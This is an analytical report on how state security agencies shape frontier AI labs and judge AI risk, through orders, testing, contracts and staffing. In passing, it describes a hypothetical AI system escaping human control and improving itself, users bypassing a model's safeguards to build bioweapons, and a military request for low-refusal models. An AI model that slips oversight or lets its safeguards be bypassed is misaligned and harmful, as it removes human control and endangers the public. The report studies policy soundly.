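# How states' security interests shape frontier AI development and how governments judge its risks

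## The three claims and how they can be tested

Frontier AI development means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies do most of it, largely with private money and for paying customers. But a model that can repair software can usually also break into it, and a model that summarises company reports can also summarise intercepted messages. Armed forces and spy agencies therefore want these models for themselves and worry about who else will get them.

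U.S. officials now state this interest openly. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference panel, "We want access to all the models." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Trump picked Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI.

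Arguments about how states' security interests affect frontier AI development and governments' assessment of its risks tend to rest on three claims. Each has a weak form that is easy to accept and a strong form that would matter a great deal if true. People often defend the weak form while meaning the strong one.

One claim is that security agencies drive or shadow the frontier labs. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a security agency is a military, intelligence or signals-intelligence body of a state. An agency drives a lab if it causes the lab to build, release or withhold something when it otherwise would not have. Shadowing a lab can mean either watching it closely from outside or running a secret programme parallel to its own. In the weak form of the claim, agencies watch the labs, buy from them and occasionally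 persuade one to withhold something. In the strong form, agencies decide what the labs build and when they release it, or already own something better that nobody outside has seen.

Another claim is that AI risk is rightly understood by comparison with nuclear weapons. The weak version is that a few tools of nuclear policy carry over to AI. For example, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government place auditors inside AI companies, on the model of the resident inspectors at nuclear sites. The paper also borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, and its proposal would make sense even if AI resembled nuclear weapons in no other way. The strong version is that AI is the same kind of strategic object as nuclear weapons: possession decides conflicts, few states can have it, and the world should manage it through deterrence and treaties.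 This version has to be tested one feature at a time, by finding what made a particular nuclear policy succeed and checking whether AI has the same property.

The last claim is that governments misjudge new technological threats, mostly by underrating them. Hardly anyone would deny that they sometimes make mistakes in either direction. The strong form of the claim is that governments underrate threats so reliably that an outsider should adjust official estimates upwards. Showing this requires comparing how often each error happens, and Meyer (2016) wrote in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that researchers do not know which is more frequent.

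The three claims are partly in tension, because evidence for one can count against another. If an agency secretly tests unreleased models and asks labs to stop a dangerous line of research, that supports the claim that agencies drive the labs but counts against the claim that the government isn't paying attention.

### The labs and the agencies

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, appear in nearly every discussion. PBS lists them as the firms sometimes called "frontier labs" because they build the most advanced systems. Their main models are Claude, GPT and Gemini. In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). They release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and Semafor puts the top open models less than a year behind the frontier. Europe's leading developer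 is Mistral, in Paris. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Only the three American companies clearly meet a strict definition of "frontier lab", but a security agency in Beijing has to work with the labs within its reach.

The Pentagon is the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It oversees the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and defends sensitive US networks. A White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability, and lets companies choose whether to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect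 civilian systems such as banks and power plants. Neither CAISI nor CISA is a security agency.

Britain has a similar division of labour. GCHQ is the signals-intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the science ministry, examines models. In China, the People's Liberation Army is the armed force of the Communist Party, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence.

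In April 2026 these bodies did not act together as a single "state". After a quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon was insisting that the company was a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a company from government work. At the same time, the NSA was using Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the agency. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA reported that CISA, whose job is to help defend the companies most worried about AI-powered hacking, had no access to the model.

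### How a state can act on a lab

States can influence a lab through six main channels, but none of these by itself means that a state is driving the lab's work. That depends on what the lab would have done without the state's influence.

| Channel | What would show driving | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Funding (grants, investment, computing power) | The lab starts a project it had no other means or reason to start | The money supports work already under way |
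| Buying | The lab alters a model or its plans to win the contract | The agency buys what any large customer could buy |
| Testing, including pre-release testing | The results change or delay a release against the lab's wishes | The agency learns what the model can do, and the release goes ahead |
| Restricting (bans, export controls, requests to stop) | The lab withholds something it would have released, or drops work it would have continued | The lab ignores the request, or had already decided to stop |
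| Recruiting and lending staff | The staff turn the lab's research towards the agency's needs | The staff help the agency use a finished model |
| Secret parallel work | The lab changes course because of the secret programme | The programme runs alongside and the lab never notices: shadowing in the second sense |

Testing is the clearest case of watching. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute ran the model through hacking exercises and multi-step simulated attacks, and found it more capable than earlier models. The British government learned something about Anthropic's work without, as far as the evaluation shows, changing it. Buying is much harder to classify, because a big enough customer can shape a product without giving the company instructions. Even "access" is ambiguous. Defense One points out that it could mean the NSA uses a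 model through the company's own service, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives it to test the security of classified networks. Only the second would give an agency much independence from the lab.

Mythos is the clearest case for distinguishing between states driving AI development and states buying its products. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that turned out to be extremely good at hacking. In one experiment, the researchers gave it known flaws in Firefox and asked for working attacks. Anthropic's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to do this. The researchers attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which are what Anthropic's commercial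 customers pay for.

Anthropic then withheld the model from the public and gave it to around 40 organisations. Within two weeks of the announcement, Axios reported that the NSA was using it. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* later cited a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic staff were working inside the agency.

Mythos had the capability before the NSA got involved. The NSA's involvement therefore amounts to buying, plus some lending of staff, and is poor evidence that the agency caused anyone to build Mythos. However, the account of the training is Anthropic's own, and the company would have reasons to play down any government role. The order of events also settles the matter only for this model. If those engineers bring the NSA's wishes back to Anthropic and the next model is different as a result, the relationship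 will have changed from buying to driving.

The best public evidence of driving so far involves a government restraining labs. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked the labs to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If this happened against the labs' wishes, it counts as driving by any definition.

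This report comes from one outlet, names no sources for the central facts, and leaves it unclear whether all the labs complied. Two days later, the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). But an agency could truthfully say that about technology in general while asking for a halt to one line of research. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request. Even if every detail of the report is right, a lab already uneasy about its own results might have paused without being asked. The labs had brought the problem to the government themselves, and VandeHei says they welcomed the NSA's public warning about encryption. The report makes driving more likely, at least for this one kind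 of research, but it provides very little evidence about whether agencies choose what the labs build.

### What counts as underrating a threat

Underrating a threat means assigning it too low a probability, or devoting too little effort to addressing it, given the evidence available at the time. Threat inflation is the opposite error. Political scientists often reserve the term for leaders who deliberately exaggerate a danger, but an honest overestimate wastes just as much money, so the wider meaning is more useful.

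Under-reaction and threat inflation both have to be judged by what was known at the time. Meyer defines under-reaction as a failure to act early or decisively enough "given available knowledge and means", which excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen or had the means to prevent. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that the Bush administration inflated the threat from Iraq in 2002 and 2003, because information that undermined many of its claims already existed during the debate. His argument does not depend on what inspectors failed to find after the invasion.

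Probability and effort come apart, and some simple arithmetic helps to show how. Suppose a threat has probability *p* of doing harm worth *L*, and a countermeasure would remove a share *r* of that harm. The countermeasure is worth its cost *c* roughly when

*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*

If a loss (*L*) of $50 billion has a 1% chance (*p*) of happening each year, a measure that would halve the loss is worth up to $250 million a year, or more to a government that is averse to large losses. Officials can undervalue such a measure by underestimating *p* or *L*, or by assuming that nothing would help. They can also estimate every term correctly and still not spend the money.

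Swine flu in 2009 shows why it helps to keep the terms separate. According to Meyer, the World Health Organization judged the spread of the virus accurately but was too slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. The estimate of *p* was good, but the estimate of *L* was too high, and many countries over-reacted.

Failing to act on a correct estimate is a different problem from making a wrong one, and it needs a different remedy. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides warning into three parts: whether analysts understood the threat, whether the warning reached people who could act, and whether those people were willing to listen. Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but they hesitated to mobilise because it would hurt the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Better analysts would not have solved that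 problem. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence described the coming attack in detail. The US government believed it, but the French and German governments did not, in part because they remembered the inflated American claims about the threat from Iraq nearly twenty years earlier.

Wasil and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI, asking separately whether the US government could detect an emergency and whether it could respond. They work through three hypothetical cases: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control case, some officials have heard that AI might rapidly improve itself and do not dismiss the idea, but they give it a lower priority than China. If their evidence warranted a higher priority, they would be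 underrating a risk they knew about.

### Secrecy, hindsight and the kinds of evidence

Secrecy hides the cases that would matter most. An agency that succeeded in driving a lab would have strong reason to keep it secret, and the encryption talks stayed secret for months. The absence of public evidence for driving is therefore only weak evidence against it. Nor can that absence be treated as evidence for driving, because the claim would then be impossible to refute. The record of official judgement is incomplete for similar reasons. Ikani notes that intelligence successes often remain classified, and that a warning which leads to prevention tends to look like a false alarm afterwards.

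Hindsight bias has a more predictable direction. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was (Roese and Vohs 2012). Meyer gives the example of the Rwandan genocide, for which writers have cited many early warnings, though on closer inspection these often lacked detail or credibility. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) therefore propose that an inquiry establish who was surprised, in what way and when, before deciding whether the mistake was excusable or negligent.

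Even a careful inquiry has trouble judging a forecast from a single case. If an agency is perfectly calibrated, the threats it calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time. So if it gives each of fifty threats a 10% chance, about five will happen. Each of those five will probably get an inquiry, which will find an official who thought the event unlikely, while the other forty-five will get no inquiry. A history based only on inquiries would wrongly suggest that the government always underrates threats.

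For these reasons, no single kind of evidence is enough to establish the three claims. Orders and testing agreements set out what agencies may do, but not how often they do it. Contracts and staff moves show real dealings, mostly unclassified ones, and in China public purchasing records provide some of the same evidence. Court disputes force companies and officials to defend their positions before a judge. Theories and simulations of a government takeover of AI can show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions, but not that it will happen. Nuclear comparisons are only as good as the features the two technologies share. Historical cases are fully subject to the hindsight problem. Forecasting records largely avoid it because the probabilities were written down beforehand, but they cover few of the threats in dispute. Governments' own statements show what officials were willing to say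 publicly about AI risk, which may differ from what they believed.

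## What US and British orders and testing agreements give security agencies

### The June order on frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which introduced the term "covered frontier model" in June 2026, is the clearest public statement of what American security agencies may ask of a frontier lab. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and cannot by itself impose new duties on private companies, so its provisions for the labs are mostly offers.

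The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up classified tests of how well a model can hack and to choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are above it. He has to consult several officials, including the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, but he doesn't need their agreement. CISA is also poorly placed to challenge him, because it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Since the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

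The order also offers a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether a model still under development will count as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" outside government that will get it early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described them as a review before public release. If those partners then spend two months patching their systems, the government will have seen the model three months before the public does.

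The order's ban on mandatory licensing is narrow. Under its wording, nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models, so officials cannot cite the section as their authority for a licence. They keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and later in June the administration used an export-control order to restrict Anthropic's models.

### How 90 days became 30

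An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, had phoned Trump that morning, worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Twelve days later he signed a revised version without a ceremony.

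The final order kept the NSA's classified benchmark and the sentence about licensing from the leaked draft, but dropped the review period. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post in which Sacks called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would mean about six models under review at once, and a 30-day review about two. A lab that spends five weeks on its own final checks could complete a 30-day review during that time, but a 90-day review would delay the model's release by another eight weeks.

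The episode counts against the strong claim that security agencies drive the labs. One phone call from an ally of the industry was enough to postpone an optional programme, which later returned with a third of the original time. But the objectors did not challenge the NSA's role. Frazier and Rozenshtein also report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed, and that more than 60 of Trump's political allies had just asked him to make testing compulsory.

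### The memorandum to the security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive to the agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mainly meant to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It requires agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also gave them 120 days to update their purchasing procedures, to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

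That last aim counts against the view that the agencies already have better AI than the labs, since the White House evidently assumed that security staff had worse models than the public. The memorandum is meant to address the problem of agencies falling behind, but a small secret programme could still exist. Agencies may develop AI internally where commercial products don't suit them, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

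The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract alone can't guarantee this, because a lab that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off. The Pentagon could sue for breach of contract, but only a copy on machines outside the lab's control would keep the model running. "Materially modify" might also cover routine work such as tightening a model's safeguards or retiring an old version. If agencies enforce the rule strictly, labs will have to keep a frozen version for the military or ask permission before updating it. Security interests would then shape development, but only of the version the government buys.

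As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, a requirement that extends to subcontractors. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to reappear as contract requirements. However, the memorandum does not define a "pattern", and agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or urgent operations. An agency that badly wants a model could therefore keep using it, much as the NSA continued to use Mythos while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

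Under the memorandum, the NSA and other agencies are to share threat intelligence with willing companies, run joint attack exercises, protect data centres and help vet staff. One purpose is to stop distillation, in which a rival queries a model repeatedly to build an imitation of it. These services would also be a good way to watch a lab, because officials who vet its staff and probe its defences will learn who works there and how it stores its models.

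The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents differing views on how much this changed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a real shift in testing. Biden's system sent frontier models to a civilian standards body, whereas the security agencies are now to have their own test range and methods. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, partly because both documents hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI.

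EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices. The 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, has no such list, only an instruction to write a governance policy within 90 days. On paper, then, it restricts agencies less than the 2024 memorandum did and places more conditions on companies.

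### Testing at the Commerce Department

Labs were giving the government early access to models through CAISI well before the June order. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

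Security agencies can take part in CAISI's work. Evaluators from across government may join the tests, and they give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI convenes from specialists at several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. An intelligence agency could therefore learn a good deal about an unreleased model without signing its own agreement with the developer.

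After the June order, officials disputed who should do this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) then published a letter from the Republican senator asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that CAISI had lost one leader after four days and the next after three months.

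CAISI's published work doesn't show whether the pause took place. NIST lists several evaluations from after June, but they cover Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The evaluations of individual models it lists from the previous year also covered a Chinese developer's models, so an order not to discuss American models publicly would have changed the list very little.

CAISI, now officially NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, so the NSA has not taken over all testing. The White House has also been bringing the centre closer. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move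 there. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

### Testing in Britain

The AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models because leading developers voluntarily agreed, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. The institute and CAISI's predecessor later jointly tested an unreleased model, and the institute has also evaluated Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Governments can test open-weight models without such an agreement. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found, as Khanna quotes them, that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

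The institute has had ties to British intelligence from the start. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Her seat gave GCHQ a say in what the taskforce looked for. It does not show that GCHQ receives the models or the detailed results, and much less is public about that than about the equivalent American arrangements. These arrangements also do not give GCHQ any power comparable to the NSA director's power to designate a model.

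### One model from training to release

Suppose an American lab trains a closed model, one whose weights it does not release, and the model turns out to be extremely good at hacking. The lab wants to sell it to the public and the Pentagon.

| Stage | What a security agency can see | Whether it can delay or stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Little, unless the lab accepts help with security or asks whether the model will count as covered | No |
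| CAISI testing | How the model performs, perhaps without safeguards, if the agency's evaluators join in | Only if the lab reacts to the results |
| NSA designation | The model's score on the classified benchmark | No, because the label carries no duties under the order |
| Government access, up to 30 days | The model itself | It can delay the model if the lab takes part and would otherwise have moved sooner |
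| Early access for trusted partners | Which organisations get the model | Only if the lab waits for the government to agree on the partners |
| Public release | What any user can see, plus the results of later CAISI tests | Not under the order, though export controls or an informal request might |
| Military use | How the model performs in government work | It can withhold approval for changes to the military's version, or end the contract |

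Agencies get access to models late in development. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. By then the lab has already decided what to train the model for and paid for the training, but it can still change the safeguards, the release date and the list of customers. These orders and agreements therefore give agencies some influence over when and to whom a lab releases a model, but hardly any over what it builds.

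A lab that refused to take part would make the NSA's job harder, since the agency cannot easily benchmark a model it cannot use. But the NSA could wait for the model's release or rely on what CAISI had seen, so refusing would probably only delay the label.

Publishing the weights would take the model out of the framework. Axios reports that the framework excludes open models and expressly imposes no restrictions on them after release. The best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, so the government's review probably gives defenders only a year or so before hackers can download a comparable model.

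### Whether taking part is really voluntary

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to the order as soon as it appeared. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He is right about the text, because the benchmark is classified and the order has no appeal procedure. Under its closing provisions, it also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

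The order's defenders are right that, under its text, handing over a model is optional and takes at most 30 days. According to Fortune (2026), the White House described the order as a way for labs to share models voluntarily and said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

The two sides' underlying disagreement is over what will happen to a model once it has the label. The order attaches no penalty, but officials who have classed a model as a dangerous hacking tool could then use some other power, and a lab that expects this will not feel free to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that involuntary licensing had already arrived. The administration had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the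 government's request.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. If the government's request held it back, then security interests did shape the release, delaying it by a few weeks. The delay is weaker evidence about the June order, because the voluntary framework did not exist until August and officials had found other ways to restrict both models. Critics therefore have good grounds for saying that labs cannot safely ignore the government, but weaker grounds for attributing this to the order.

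Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, preferred a settled procedure to access through back channels on terms that officials set case by case. With a settled procedure, a lab could at least compare a request with the rules, though this argument is strongest if the rules are public.

### What was in place by December 2026

The White House finished the framework on schedule at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Axios learned some of the framework's contents from people at the meetings. The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. This scope looks broader than the order's test, which depends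 on hacking alone. The government has to keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them.

Companies that weren't invited still did not know what the framework said. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. The memorandum is also hard to check because several of the documents it calls for are internal or classified, though its deadlines passed on 3 September and 3 October.

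Even complete published rules would not show how often agencies use them. In August, NSA official Tim Kosiba said he wanted access to "all the models" while describing the agency's talks with frontier companies. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his comments did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running. Similarly, CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many of them changed or delayed a release.

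Most of what is known about actual use comes from unnamed officials. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency then lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, during the export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and had to wait for the administration to lift its restrictions.

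## Contracts, staff and secret work

### What the Pentagon pays

Security agencies' known contracts with the frontier labs are far too small to give the agencies control over what the labs build, though payment would be the simplest explanation for such control.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. CDAO (2025) described a "commercial-first approach", which meant starting from products the labs already sold and applying them to military tasks. OpenAI's contract seems to be one it had received a month earlier, which Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) described as an award to develop prototypes.

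The $200 million is a ceiling and commits the Pentagon to spending very little. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025, it set aside only about $2 million.

Later agreements had no published prices. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the terms prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, for networks that carry secret and top-secret data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) gives no dollar values for these agreements, but reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil,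 the department's AI service for unclassified work, in its first five months.

The Army signed a much larger software agreement with Palantir in August 2025, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir sells data-analysis software that runs other companies' models, and is not a frontier lab itself. Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon's classified work through Palantir, so some military money reaches the labs indirectly.

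The July 2025 contracts run for two years, according to Bowden's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (2025), so a lab that earned the full $200 million would receive an average of about $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI.

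| Lab and quarter | Revenue | $25 million as a share | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% | 14% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | 0.25% | 2% |

The last column assumes that two years of payments arrived in a single quarter, which gives the Pentagon the largest possible share of revenue. Anthropic's 2026 figures are also hypothetical, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models. The Pentagon's potential share of Anthropic's revenue fell twelvefold in a year because other customers spent much more. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* had already called $200 million "pocket change" for Google and OpenAI.

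Anthropic's own figure is consistent with this. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the company put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), and security agencies account for only part of that. But the figure may leave out sales through Palantir or cloud companies, and Anthropic had probably lost some government business by then because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

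SpaceX, which now develops Grok, would depend on the US government even if it sold no AI, because it launches military satellites. It told its investors that good relations with US agencies are crucial to its businesses, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

### How a small customer gets leverage

Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can also limit a lab's exports. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic has warned investors that something similar could happen again.

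Anthropic could have earned at most $200 million from its Pentagon contract, which is about 26 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A government order that took all its models offline for two days would cost it more than that. A lab therefore has good reason to keep the government happy even if it never expects to make much money from government work.

The government has several other ways to help or hurt a lab:

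- **Clearances.** Engineers need security clearances to do classified work, and the government decides who gets them. A lab without cleared staff cannot compete for that work or read classified warnings about attacks on its own systems.
- **Permits.** Data centres need power lines, sometimes new power plants, and occasionally federal land. Slow approvals can hold up a lab's next training run.
- **Chips.** The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, so it has a say in where American labs and their partners can build data centres abroad.
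- **Legal favour.** Officials can call a company a supply-chain risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. They can also support a company in court or grant it an exemption.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, which suggests that they value the relationship more than the revenue. They presumably hoped for goodwill and larger contracts later.

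Most of these powers are better suited to stopping something than to ordering it. The Commerce Department can block a release, but it can't easily use an export rule to direct what a lab invents. The threat of a block could still affect a lab's plans. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic of the June restrictions who expected a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. If a lab holds back a model because it fears an order that nobody has issued, security interests have driven the decision, but there is no document to prove it.

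Governments can also use contracts to ask for specific model behaviour. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the relationship as intimate. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that, according to one of the records, the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Through requests like this, a government customer can start to direct what labs build. But the request alone doesn't establish what OpenAI delivered, and a lab could satisfy it by loosening the safeguards only on the military's copy of the model.

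The Pentagon has also signed up more suppliers, so if one lab rejects its terms, another can take the work. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," DefenseScoop reports. But a lab that gets less than 1% of its revenue from government can also afford to lose the work, as Anthropic chose to do. Neither side therefore has much leverage over the other in a contract negotiation, and the government has more as a regulator.

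### People who move between agencies and labs

Paul Nakasone, a general who ran the NSA from 2018 until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. A year later, the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army on commercial technology. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, and Bob McGrew had been its chief research officer. The other two came from Meta and Palantir.

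Former officials have also taken jobs at the labs. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security policy. Sasha Baker, formerly a senior Pentagon policy official, took a similar job at OpenAI.

People with security backgrounds may have more formal power at Anthropic. A trust chooses most of the company's directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists national security among the trustees' four fields of expertise, alongside AI safety, public policy and social enterprise. A trustee with a security background could therefore help decide who runs the company. But expertise in national security doesn't imply loyalty to an agency, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

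These ties make it easier for agencies and labs to understand each other. A former NSA director knows which capabilities will alarm the agency and whom to call about them. A product executive who advises the Army learns what soldiers want. This can happen without anyone passing on instructions, and so far there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

The labs' interest in military work also seems to have come before some of the appointments. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined. His appointment looks more like a consequence of that change than its cause, although he may have influenced later decisions.

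Anthropic's case suggests that such ties give officials limited influence over a lab. By its own account, the company was the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and had supported the military since June 2024. In 2025 it appointed an advisory council that included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defence secretary. A few months later the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials would have had little reason to fight Anthropic in public if personal ties had let them steer it quietly. The connections may even have hurt the company, since some of its best-known recruits had served under Biden.

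If a lab changed a decision after someone joined, and the new decision made little commercial sense, that would be stronger evidence of influence. For example, the lab might move scarce researchers from a profitable product to a problem only an intelligence agency cared about.

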